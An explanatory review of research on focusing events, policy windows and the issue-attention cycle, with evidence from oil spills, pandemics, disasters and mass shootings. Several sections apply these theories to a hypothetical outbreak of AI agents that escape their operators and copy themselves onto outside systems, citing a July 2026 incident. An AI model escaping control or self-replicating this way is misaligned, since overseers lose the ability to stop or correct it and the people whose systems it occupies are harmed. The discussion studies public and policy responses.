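# Focusing events, issue-attention cycles and what makes a technology incident drive policy change

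## What is a focusing event, and how can it lead to new policy?

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a problem. Oil spills, earthquakes and plane crashes are the standard examples. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) gave it the narrower meaning that most disaster policy researchers now use. Much of the research since then is about why some disasters lead to new laws and others don't.

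The events in this literature are nearly all physical, and most happened in the United States. If AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped from the people running them and spread, governments might legislate, or the story might fade within a month or two. There is no full-scale case to study yet, so any prediction has to start from what followed other kinds of accident.

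### The agenda and the three streams

The agenda is the list of problems that officials are giving serious attention at a given time, and it is short because attention is scarce. Government as a whole can handle hundreds of subjects at once because each has its own committees, agency staff and lobbyists, who together form what political scientists call a policy subsystem. But the leaders of a government or legislature take up big questions more or less one after another. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes a focusing event as something that can move an issue from parallel to serial processing, terms borrowed from computing. A problem that stays in its subsystem may be well understood there for years without coming to a vote.

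Kingdon based his account of how issues reach the agenda on interviews with people in American health care and transport policy. He started from an earlier theory, the "garbage can" model of organisations developed by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. Brookings' survey *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes their description of organisations as collections of, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon kept this loose picture but divided it into three streams that run at the same time, mostly independently of one another.

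The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to do something about. Officials notice them through indicators such as accident statistics, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. Kingdon thought that a problem often needs "a little push" because the numbers alone don't get it noticed. The policy stream holds proposals, such as draft bills, think-tank schemes and regulations that civil servants have long wanted. The politics stream consists of election results, the positions of interest groups, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

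A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, making change possible. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska opened one in 1989. Legislation on cleaning up oil spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years, but public outrage at the damage broke the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Most windows end less well. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so a solution may have to exist beforehand. In Kingdon's account, the remedy may well exist before anyone identifies the problem, whereas textbooks used to describe policymaking as finding a problem, then designing a remedy, then choosing it.

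Someone has to connect a proposal to a problem. Kingdon calls this person or group a policy entrepreneur, who invests time and reputation in the proposal and waits for a chance to make the connection. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues note in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that entrepreneurs may be elected politicians, officials, members of interest groups or committed citizens. To succeed, they need a persuasive story about the problem, a solution that is ready before they draw attention to the problem, and a moment when policymakers are willing to listen.

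The framework is popular partly because its metaphors are easy to use, but this also causes problems. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and repeats an earlier reviewer's complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without following his definitions. Kingdon meant to explain how issues get onto the agenda, and other scholars later extended the framework to explain which laws then pass.

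Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain the long quiet stretches between windows with a theory they call punctuated equilibrium. Most of the time, they argue, a small circle of officials and interest groups runs each area of policy. Its members agree on what the problem is, few outsiders take an interest, and rules change only slightly. When attention does rise, it is usually critical. Newcomers see the subject differently, the circle loses its monopoly, and policy that hardly moved for decades can change a great deal in a few years. American nuclear power is one of their cases. The Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress had run the field on the premise that nuclear energy was cheap, abundant and safe. By the mid-1970s an image of risk had replaced that premise, and several congressional committees and a new regulator had replaced the old circle. This change was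 under way five years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people still credit with ending the industry's growth, so a burst of policy change doesn't always need a disaster to start it.

### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Birkland would drop symbols and personal experience from the definition because, he argues, only a crisis or disaster happens at a definite time and place. His own 1997 definition, which Petridou and colleagues quote in full, has five parts.

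A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. Earthquakes strike without warning, and hurricanes with a few days' notice. Kingdon had already contrasted plane crashes with car crashes. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place at once, while road deaths come a few at a time. Aviation is therefore much more prone to focusing events than driving.

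A focusing event causes harm or reveals the possibility of future, perhaps greater, harm, so a near miss can qualify. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable area or on a "community of interest", a group that shares something other than location. The setting also affects how people react. Birkland suggests that if the Exxon Valdez had spilled its oil beside an already industrial area, people might have seen it as one more insult to the environment. The spill instead happened in a place Americans thought of as pristine wilderness, and it shocked them.

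Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time, so nobody can prepare an explanation before the others hear of it. An oil company that learns of its spill from the same broadcast as everyone else has to argue about it in public from the first day.

Birkland calls all this a definition of a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw. He describes the theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that researchers look back over about two years and measure the attention an event drew. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If only events that drew attention counted as focusing events, the claim that focusing events draw attention would be true by definition. Researchers can instead identify potential focusing events by their features and then ask how many mattered. In *During Disaster*,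 DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) review the research and note that many did not.

### From the event to the statute

In Birkland's account, focusing events influence policy largely through people who already cared about the subject. The damage is obvious enough to need little argument. News coverage follows, especially when there are strong pictures and sympathetic victims. By 1989 broadcasters could send images of the Alaskan spill to the rest of the country in real time, and Birkland wonders whether the same spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier.

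Groups then mobilise. Those that want change describe the event as a policy failure that would not have happened, or would have done less damage, "if only" government had adopted the measure they favour. Those that like existing policy see the threat just as quickly. The two sides fight over how many people get involved, which the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider analysed as the expansion and containment of conflict. Advocates of change try to widen the audience beyond specialists, among whom they have usually been losing. Their opponents try to keep the audience small and slow the process down. Delay helps them because alarm fades and people begin to see the costs of acting, a pattern that Anthony Downs described in his issue-attention cycle.

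Congressional hearings leave a record of who took part in this contest and what they said. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups testified more often than before and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they spoke of oil spills as a general problem and avoided tying it to the Exxon Valdez. Their attempt to contain the issue failed, and Congress passed a statute after the hearings.

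Unlike the oil spill, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did no visible damage, and by all accounts it killed nobody. The nuclear industry was much readier to discuss it before Congress than the oil companies later were to discuss their spill. Its advocates presented the accident as a success, saying that redundant safety systems had worked. Nuclear policy was already bitterly polarised and the old promotional regime had gone, so the accident had less to change. Birkland points to both the ambiguous damage and the existing politics to explain the difference, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed from one spill and one meltdown.

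In 2019 he reconsidered this model and judged it too mechanical. He had assumed that an event brings new information, which narrows the argument about causes and so makes a remedy easier to choose. The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not follow that pattern. The hijackers carried box cutters and sprays past airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock, which would seem to point to two fixes. Congress addressed both, but the debate also covered bomb detectors, controls on airport employees and many other measures that aviation specialists had been discussing for years. Outside aviation, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which included many provisions the political right had long wanted, over a year before there was an official commission on the attacks to learn from.

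A single event may also not be enough to change policy. Kingdon wrote that focusing events need to be accompanied by ideas already in circulation and, often, by similar events. A second crash soon after the first can make what looked like a fluke look like a trend. The transport experts he interviewed brought up aviation accidents only in the 1979 interviews, after a mid-air collision over San Diego late in 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago a few months later. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods suggesting that policy windows tend to open after experience has accumulated, and seldom after one-off events.

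### Attention, agenda, adoption, enforcement

People who say that a disaster "had an effect" may mean any of four things. The event may have drawn attention, which shows up in news stories, searches and opinion polls. It may have put a problem on the agenda, so that legislators hold hearings, make speeches and introduce bills. It may have led a legislature or regulator to adopt a binding rule. Or somebody may enforce that rule, with inspectors, penalties and changed behaviour. Policy change, or reform, begins only with adoption, so hearings, letters, bills and voluntary promises do not count as reform.

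Scholars have confused the public's agenda with that of policymakers. *A Failure to Communicate*, by Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, separates two research traditions that both use the term "agenda setting". Media scholars use it to refer to the public's agenda, while policy scholars use it to refer to the policymakers'. The two agendas often move together after a disaster, so researchers may be tempted to measure one and report on the other.

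After school shootings in the United States, policy change tends to stall between agenda and adoption. Reporters and members of Congress offered many explanations for the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School, including guns, video games, lax parenting and shortfalls in funding for violence prevention. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found much the same range of explanations in the press and the *Congressional Record*. Congress responded much more narrowly, with harsher penalties for school shooters and money for security and violence prevention, because it could legislate on those matters. Restricting entertainment would have raised constitutional problems, and schools are mainly a local responsibility.

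Adopting a policy also does not settle how it will work in practice. In March 2020 Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses during the pandemic and forgave the loans on certain conditions. Owners soon complained about a condition that limited how much of a loan could go to overheads instead of wages, and Congress loosened the rules that June.

### Would a rogue AI outbreak qualify?

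A rogue AI outbreak is an event in which AI agents keep running, and perhaps copying themselves, on outside systems without anyone's permission or control. The closest real case is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. People who discuss such events often use the term "warning shot" for a less than catastrophic event that shows a larger danger in time for people to act on it. A warning shot differs from a focusing event. An outbreak that only a company's security team understood might be an excellent warning shot, but it would draw only that team's attention.

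A first outbreak of runaway agents would fit the rarity criterion in Birkland's definition. Even if the agents only ran up strangers' computing bills, the outbreak would meet the harm criterion if people could reasonably see it as a sign that something worse was possible. That leaves a lot to interpretation, though, and Three Mile Island shows that an industry can interpret an accident with no visible damage in its own favor. A developer that had shut down its runaway agents could describe the shutdown as proof that the safeguards worked.

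It is doubtful whether an outbreak of self-copying agents would be sudden. Software can copy itself in seconds, but the agents might equally sit on rented servers for weeks, doing little that anyone would report. Even so, the public could discover a slow outbreak all at once, for instance through a leak, and the moment of discovery probably matters more for attention than the rate of copying.

An outbreak fits the criterion of place even less well. Copies of a model running in thirty countries would leave no single damaged site to film, unlike an oil spill on the Alaskan shoreline. Birkland allows the "place" of an event to be an organisation, so people might locate an outbreak in the company whose model it was, if someone could establish which company that was. The customers of one cloud provider, or hospitals that use the same software, might count as the community of interest.

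The last criterion fits worst. The developer or a hosting company would probably notice the odd traffic first, and might know about it for days or weeks before any regulator or newspaper did. It could use that time to contain the agents and to prepare an account of what happened. An oil company doesn't get that head start when its tanker is on the evening news.

### What COVID-19 did to the definition

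COVID-19 dominated politics even though it failed several of the same criteria. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked the pandemic against each of his criteria. It was rare and plainly harmful. They did not count it as sudden for American policymakers, since doctors in China had identified the disease in December 2019 and the first known cases of community spread in the United States came in late February. It was global, so it had no definable location. Officials also knew about it before the public did. Chinese authorities reported the cluster of infections on 31 December, and the American disease-control agency had activated its incident management structure by 7 January, but widespread press coverage began only in February and March. The *New York Times* did run a story on 6 January, so the public learned later more because people hadn't noticed the news than because officials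 kept it secret.

One study of the pandemic's effect on the agenda counted mentions of five novel diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* for each quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, and compared them with the number of human cases. It reports that an increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the *Times*. The true figures are probably higher, because the coefficients in this kind of model are on a logarithmic scale, and the one for the *Record*, 0.706, would normally mean that entries roughly doubled. Either way, the estimates rest on only nine months of the pandemic. Case numbers are also a poor guide to attention across diseases. For avian influenza, one standard deviation was only about eight cases, yet it was associated with about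 32% more entries in the *Record*.

Congress also passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. In the authors' view, these laws paid for relief, testing and care and made existing programmes more flexible, but none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. They compare this response to the money governments send to a flooded town, and distinguish it from the lesson-learning that produced the Oil Pollution Act. However, they expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic receded.

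One paper concludes that researchers had drawn too sharp a line between focusing events, which happen suddenly, and indicators, which build up gradually. If indicators accumulate fast enough, politicians and the public begin to treat them as a single event. The paper therefore classifies problems by how quickly cases accumulate and how long the effects last.

| Cases accumulate | Effects last | Example | What the authors expect from policymakers |
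|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | Weeks to a couple of months | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention and little change |
| Gradually | Many months or years | Avian influenza | Preparation in advance, such as changes to vaccine liability law |
| Rapidly | Weeks to a couple of months | SARS in 2003; most natural disasters | A burst of attention that fades, with limited learning |
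| Rapidly | Many months or years | COVID-19 | Several policy windows, with relief measures first |

A problem can move from one row to another. A virus that has circulated at a low level for years may begin to spread quickly, and agents that had been copying themselves slowly might do the same. Such an outbreak would not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, but it could still open a policy window, or a series of them, each on a different aspect of the problem. A long outbreak would help, because a proposal that was not ready for the first window might be ready for the third.

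That route depends on somebody keeping count. According to the paper, attention during the pandemic gathered at milestones such as the first 100,000 deaths. Reporters could mark those milestones because health authorities published running totals. For rogue agents, some organisation would have to find the copies, tell them apart from ordinary software and publish a figure that others believed. That figure would leave out any copies that stayed hidden.

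## How does public attention rise and fall, and what does it leave behind?

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans rarely keep their attention on one domestic problem for long, even if it is serious and unsolved. He thought public interest in most domestic problems rises suddenly and then fades, and he called this pattern the issue-attention cycle. He was writing about pollution, where public interest had grown much faster than the environment itself had changed.

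### The five stages

The cycle starts with a pre-problem stage, when a bad condition alarms some experts or interest groups but the public takes little notice. Downs thought conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public becomes interested, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

The next stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, suddenly makes people aware of the problem. They are frightened, but they also believe that society can fix it fairly soon. Downs attributed this confidence to an American habit of seeing obstacles as external to society, and so believing that enough effort will remove them without changing how society works. Voters also press politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.

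In the third stage people realise that solving the problem would take a lot of money and also sacrifices by large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit some people, often millions. Cars, for example, cause congestion and smog, but people keep buying them because they want to get around. At first almost everyone hopes for a technical fix that spares them the sacrifice, and occasionally one turns up. Downs doubted that one would turn up for the most pressing social problems, in which one group exploits another or keeps for itself something that others want.

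Interest then declines so gradually that it is hard to say when the fourth stage begins. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By this time the public has usually become alarmed about another issue, which attracts more attention because it is newer.

In the post-problem stage, the issue sits in what Downs called a "prolonged limbo", with occasional revivals of interest. But governments may have set up institutions, programmes and policies while interest was high, and he wrote that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has never discovered.

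His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up early in the War on Poverty. By 1972 poverty had faded as a public issue, but the office still existed and many of its programmes had done well, though with far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced the office with another agency in the mid-1970s and abolished that one in 1981. Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, outlived both, which suggests that a programme may persist after the agency that began it is gone.

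### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs did not think every problem behaves this way. Those that do generally have three properties, at least to some degree.

Most people suffer from the problem much less than a minority does. That minority may number in the millions, but Downs estimated that it is usually under 15% of the population, which is too few to hold everyone else's attention.

The suffering also comes from social arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful minority. Downs gave the example of the ban on spending fuel-tax revenue on public transport, which suited car owners and the highway lobby while the urban poor went without a decent bus service.

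Finally, the problem isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is. While television showed riots every night, people wanted to know what had caused them. That interest fell sharply once the riots ended or the cameras left.

### Fifty years of federal agencies

Downs relied on his own impression of how interest comes and goes. Peters and Hogwood wanted to measure it (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). They also thought his essay left open the important question of whether people realise the cost of solving a problem before the government acts, or only after it has passed a law and tried to carry it out. If people realise it late, agencies and programmes already exist, and these don't automatically end when interest drops.

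The two political scientists used changes in the organisation of the American federal government as their measure. Setting up, replacing or abolishing an office takes an explicit decision, whereas a budget can grow without one as more people become entitled to a benefit. They collected 2,071 such changes, dating from March 1933 to July 1982, from the government's official manual and sorted them by policy area. The measure misses some shifts in policy, such as when the Army Corps of Engineers changed its approach to the environment a great deal without changing its structure much.

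Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s under the New Deal, defence in the 1940s, and welfare and transport in the 1960s. Two-thirds of all changes in environmental organisations came between 1970 and 1982.

Downs's claim about what remains afterwards needs figures from both sides of a peak. Peters and Hogwood report that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, in five policy areas. But their "1930s" lasts less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve, which inflates the later figures. They also include education, although by their own count its activity peaked in the 1970s, and leave out housing, which peaked in the 1940s. Dividing their counts by the number of years gives a more mixed result:

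| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity settled at a higher level in three areas and a lower level in two, but it did not stop in any of them. The data support a weaker version of Downs's claim, in which government keeps working on a problem once it has started.

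Much of that later work was rebuilding. In commerce, replacements of existing organisations made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood explain this partly by arguing that when governments do a lot in a short time, they make mistakes they later have to fix.

They then compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's regular question about the most important problem facing the country, using 79 polls from 1935 to 1981. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. Welfare was the only area where the government's activity peaked first. Because the comparison is by decade, it can't distinguish a government that acted within a year of public alarm from one that took eight. They also didn't expect every problem to fade as Downs described, since a war or an energy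 crisis holds attention for as long as it lasts, even if people are tired of it.

### Problems that stay on the agenda

Later scholars found more exceptions. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith's 2015 review of the criticisms lists complaints that Downs's model has too many stages and ignores how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another. Critics also said Downs neglected how new institutions can sustain attention.

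Environmental policy, Downs's own subject, supports the point about institutions. Breeman and Timmermans (2017), in *Dynamics in Attention to Environmental Problems*, say that American research found his prediction "only partly true". Public interest in the environment peaked and declined, but politicians' attention did not disappear, and environmental policy was fairly stable once agencies existed to produce it. In Europe, they studied the conclusions of European Union summits and the annual speeches in which the Danish, Dutch, British and Spanish governments set out their plans. Attention to the environment came in cycles there too. National attention also fell as the EU took over more of the subject, so someone who read only the national speeches might mistake that shift for a loss of interest.

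Gun control in the United States is an odder case, because public interest no longer falls back as far as it once did. Goss and Lacombe (2023), in *Why Do Issues "Whose Time Has Come" Stick Around?*, collected 5,179 letters about gun laws that four American newspapers published between 1930 and 2019. The letters jump after notorious shootings and then drop, as Downs would expect, but the papers now print many more of them in quiet periods. In the three quietest years of the 1960s, they printed an average of 4 such letters a year. The equivalent figure was 19 in the 1970s and 1980s, 60 in the 1990s, 46 in the 2000s and 104 in the 2010s.

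In recent years the growth came from people who want stricter gun laws. Until the mid-2000s their opponents wrote two or three times as many letters, but by about 2010 the ratio had roughly reversed. Goss and Lacombe think that frequent mass shootings and proposals to loosen state gun laws kept people feeling threatened, and that party polarisation spread this feeling to people with no personal connection to the issue. They call this the most plausible reading of the evidence but don't claim to have isolated a cause. In 2022 Congress passed the first significant new federal gun law in nearly thirty years, and they believe the steadier pressure was important to its passage.

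### How much depends on other news

In Downs's account, a newer issue helps push the old one out of public attention. If so, the attention an event gets should depend partly on what else happens that week, which has nothing to do with how serious the event is. This is hard to test, because serious events get more coverage and more government action whether or not the coverage causes the action.

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined which of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002 received relief from the American government's disaster office. An American ambassador can usually start the relief process by declaring a disaster. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The television networks covered the shooting but not the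 storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks reported it, and the ambassador declared a disaster two days later.

Two storms could be a coincidence, so the economists looked for something that affects news coverage but not how badly people need help. They used the dates of the Olympic Games and a measure they called news pressure, the number of minutes that evening news programmes gave to their top three items. News pressure reached sixteen and a half minutes on the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict in 1995. They averaged it over the forty days after each disaster and controlled for country, disaster type, year and month.

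A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. The 6-point difference is large because only 19% of all the disasters received any relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster in the busiest news period in the sample needed about six times as many as one in the quietest.

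The effect of the Olympics on relief was just as strong when Eisensee and Strömberg excluded the four most political Games (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984). This makes it less likely that the Games affected relief by distracting officials directly, rather than through television.

News coverage made no difference to whether the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake got relief, which was certain, or to the many small landslides that had no chance of it. Averaged over all disasters, a news story probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that made the news only when little else was going on, the estimated increase is around 70 points. The standard error is 25 points, so the true effect could be much smaller and still be substantial.

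Relief is also a much smaller decision than a new law. Until 2002, an ambassador's disaster declaration initially released at most $25,000 and required no vote. The researchers expect the same forces to affect domestic policy but did not test this. Luck probably matters most for middling events, which could either lead the news or go unreported. Companies can also influence when news of an incident comes out, which isn't possible with a storm. A developer that discovers an escaped agent may have some choice about the day it tells the public, and could pick one when reporters are busy with something else.

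### Would interest in rogue AI fade?

A rogue AI outbreak would probably hurt few people at first. Those affected might be companies whose servers the agents had occupied, cloud customers with unexplained bills, or users of a service that went down. Everyone else would hear about it without losing anything, much as Downs described.

The benefits of the technology are spread far more widely. People pay for agents because they can work unsupervised on outside systems, the same ability that would let them escape. Developers and cloud companies earn money from that demand and have good reason to lobby for it. The public might at first assume that a software patch will fix the problem. If it didn't, people would learn that control meant slower releases, identity checks for anyone renting computing power, or agents that keep stopping to ask permission. On Downs's account, enthusiasm for solving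 the problem would then start to fade.

It is harder to say how long the subject would hold public attention. A first outbreak would make a gripping story, partly because so many films have told one like it. After a week or two, though, reporters might have little to show except rented servers. But developers keep releasing new models, and each release gives reporters a reason to return to the subject.

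The issue-attention cycle looks like a good first guess for a small, contained outbreak. It is a worse guess for an outbreak that keeps doing damage, which would hold attention as a war does, or for a series of outbreaks over which the political parties took opposite sides, as they have over guns. Fading interest could also be more dangerous here than in Downs's examples. He thought conditions had usually improved by the time the public noticed them, whereas the risk from AI agents could keep growing after people stop paying attention, as the agents become more capable.

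### What to build while people are watching

If public attention is likely to fade, reformers should care more about what they get adopted at its peak than about how high it rises. They need enough attention to open a policy window, but beyond that, another week of headlines helps little unless it leads to something lasting. This is an inference from what happened to agencies and programmes after the peaks, because none of these studies compares high peaks with low ones.

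Peters and Hogwood point out that if a public body already exists when a problem is debated again, nobody has to argue that the subject is government's business. The body has staff and money, and often a defined group of clients with a right to be consulted. These people can resist reform as well as promote it, particularly if their jobs depend on the existing rules. But the body keeps working through years when newspapers ignore the problem, whereas a hearing ends within a day and a company's voluntary promise needs someone to keep checking it.

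For rogue AI, public attention could leave behind something modest, such as an office with a permanent budget and a legal duty to collect reports of escaped agents. The first version needn't be perfect, because earlier bursts of activity were followed by so much rebuilding that Congress would probably have to redesign the office within a few years anyway. The office could also publish a running count of escapes, which slow outbreaks otherwise lack, so that legislators would have a record from before any sudden jump.

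## How often do disasters change policy?

People who write about disasters and reform usually start with a reform and look back for its causes. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, for example, and they explain the act by pointing to shocking pictures, an obvious polluter and years of stalled bills. Any of these may have mattered, but other spills may have had the same features and led to no reform, and hardly anyone writes about those.

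### Why famous cases mislead

Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome, because the researcher has picked cases by how they ended. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten out of 100 incidents led to new laws, and that eight of those ten produced shocking pictures. A researcher who studied only those ten could not tell whether pictures help bring about reform, because that depends on how many of the other 90 incidents also produced shocking pictures. The table shows two possibilities.

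| Invented incidents | Led to reform | Did not | Share that led to reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, shocking pictures | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Version A, no such pictures | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Version B, shocking pictures | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Version B, no such pictures | 2 | 78 | 2.5% |

In version A, pictures make no difference. Most incidents have them, so most of the incidents that led to reform have them too. In version B, an incident with pictures is sixteen times as likely to lead to reform as one without. Somebody who studied only the ten reforms would see eight incidents with pictures and two without in both versions, and would not learn that nine in ten incidents led to no reform.

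Adding a few well-known incidents that failed to change policy, such as the Columbine shooting, only partly helps, because those incidents still became famous. A better method is to start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a database of earthquakes, and see what followed each entry. Few researchers have done this. Most earlier work on natural hazards studied single cases or small groups of cases, and it concluded that some disasters bring major change while others entrench existing policy.

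### Which crises reach the leaders' agenda

The European Council, the regular summit of the European Union's heads of state and government, publishes conclusions that show what the leaders discussed. In *Upsetting the agenda*, Alexandrova (2015) checked these conclusions against databases of disasters, armed conflicts and terrorist attacks outside the EU between 1975 and 2012. She included disasters that killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, and attacks that killed or injured at least 100. The leaders discussed 97 of the resulting 4,725 potential focusing events, or about 2%.

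The summit conclusions alone would give a very different impression. A crisis came up at more than half of the summits, and events outside the EU account for 9% of the conclusions' text. Crises take up a good deal of the leaders' time, but there are far more of them than any summit could discuss.

About 7% of the conflicts and attacks reached the agenda, compared with 0.5% of the disasters. Alexandrova's regression implies that, with other factors held constant, a disaster's odds of reaching the agenda were about a tenth of those of a conflict or attack. (Her text gives the difference as 0.10%, apparently because she read an odds ratio of 0.10 as a percentage.) An extra 1,000 deaths raised a disaster's odds by less than 1%.

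The European Council did not mention the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which killed over 200,000 people. EU foreign ministers held an emergency meeting on Haiti, but the leaders' next summit was entirely about the Greek debt crisis. In 1990 the Council had issued a declaration on an earthquake in Iran with far fewer casualties. The Council was also less likely to mention an event if it happened in a year with many others, or in a country where such events were common.

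Leaders presumably pay more attention to disasters at home, so 2% is probably too low for domestic events. The databases also left out some events that the leaders did discuss, including two large oil spills that caused no human casualties. The study covers only the agenda, so it doesn't show whether any of the 97 events led to a binding rule.

### Disasters and national policy in 85 countries

In 2005 governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations programme to reduce harm from natural hazards. In four rounds between 2007 and 2015, countries rated their own progress on 22 activities from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, used these ratings to test whether disasters lead to better policy.

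For each of 85 countries, they calculated the change in average rating from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015. They compared this change with the country's number of hazard events in 2007–2011, and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses. A flood that is routine in one country would be extraordinary in another, so they divided each hazard figure by the country's own long-term average. They tried averages going back ten, twenty, thirty and forty years. Their records covered 10,976 events in all.

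Nohrstedt and colleagues found no relationship between how much countries had suffered from disasters and how much progress they reported. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, so countries that had suffered more than usual reported, if anything, a little less progress. Allowing for national income, type of hazard and starting score did not change this. Some researchers expect governments to learn from repeated disasters, while others expect recovery to use up the money and attention that prevention needs. The results count against the first view, but Nohrstedt and colleagues say the results don't establish the second. They think inertia in existing institutions fits the evidence better.

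About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, whether or not they had had a disaster. The average gain was small, between 0.15 and 0.25 of a point depending on the policy area. Lists of famous disasters leave out this kind of change because no disaster prompted it.

Countries varied a great deal. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their thirty-year averages, and Japan's included losses from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain, while Japan's did not change.

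Japan's score also shows the limits of the measure. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, a substantial reform, but an average of 22 ratings on natural hazards would barely reflect it. The ratings are also self-reported, mostly by public disaster management agencies. A disaster might make officials judge their own preparations more harshly, which would hide a real improvement.

Another weakness is that the disasters fall in the same years as the starting scores. If a country was hit in 2007 and had reformed by 2009, the reform would raise its starting score and shrink the measured change. All three weaknesses could make a real effect look smaller than it was. The study is good evidence against a strong general rule that more or worse disasters bring better policy. It is weaker evidence about any one disaster, and it doesn't give the share of disasters that lead to a law.

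Local governments may respond more. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, found that economic losses led cities to prepare for the kind of disaster they had just had, and for disasters generally, but only in countries with greater capacity to adapt. More frequent disasters led cities to do less about other kinds of hazard.

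### What state legislatures do after mass shootings

Mass shootings allow a stricter test, because nobody can predict which state will have one in a given year. If lawmaking changes in a state after a shooting but not in other states, the shooting is the likely cause. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, made this comparison for all fifty US states from 1990 to 2014. They counted shootings in which at least four people other than the attacker died, and left out gang violence and most killings within families. They also collected all 20,409 gun bills in the state legislatures, of which 3,199 became law.

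A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15% the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death added about 2.3%. These shootings accounted for only 0.13% of American gun deaths, but by a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting produced as many new bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. More television coverage was also associated with more bills, but the deadliest shootings get the most coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the death toll.

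The effect on laws was much less clear. The number of gun laws rose by 9%, which could easily be chance. Two people who did not know the study's purpose read a summary of each law and judged whether it tightened or loosened gun control. The results depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
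| Gun bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11%, could be chance |
| Gun laws enacted | Up 32% | Up 7%, could be chance |
| Laws that loosen gun control | Up 115% | Down, could be chance |
| Laws that tighten gun control | No clear change | No clear change |

The clearest effect of a mass shooting on the law was therefore to make guns easier to buy or carry in states that Republicans controlled. The 115% increase was from a low base, since the average state passed only about one loosening law every four years. But most people who ask whether a shooting will "lead to change" mean stricter gun laws. Republican legislators did not think they were ignoring the problem. After a shooting at Santa Fe High School in 2018, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons, and one legislator argued that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns".

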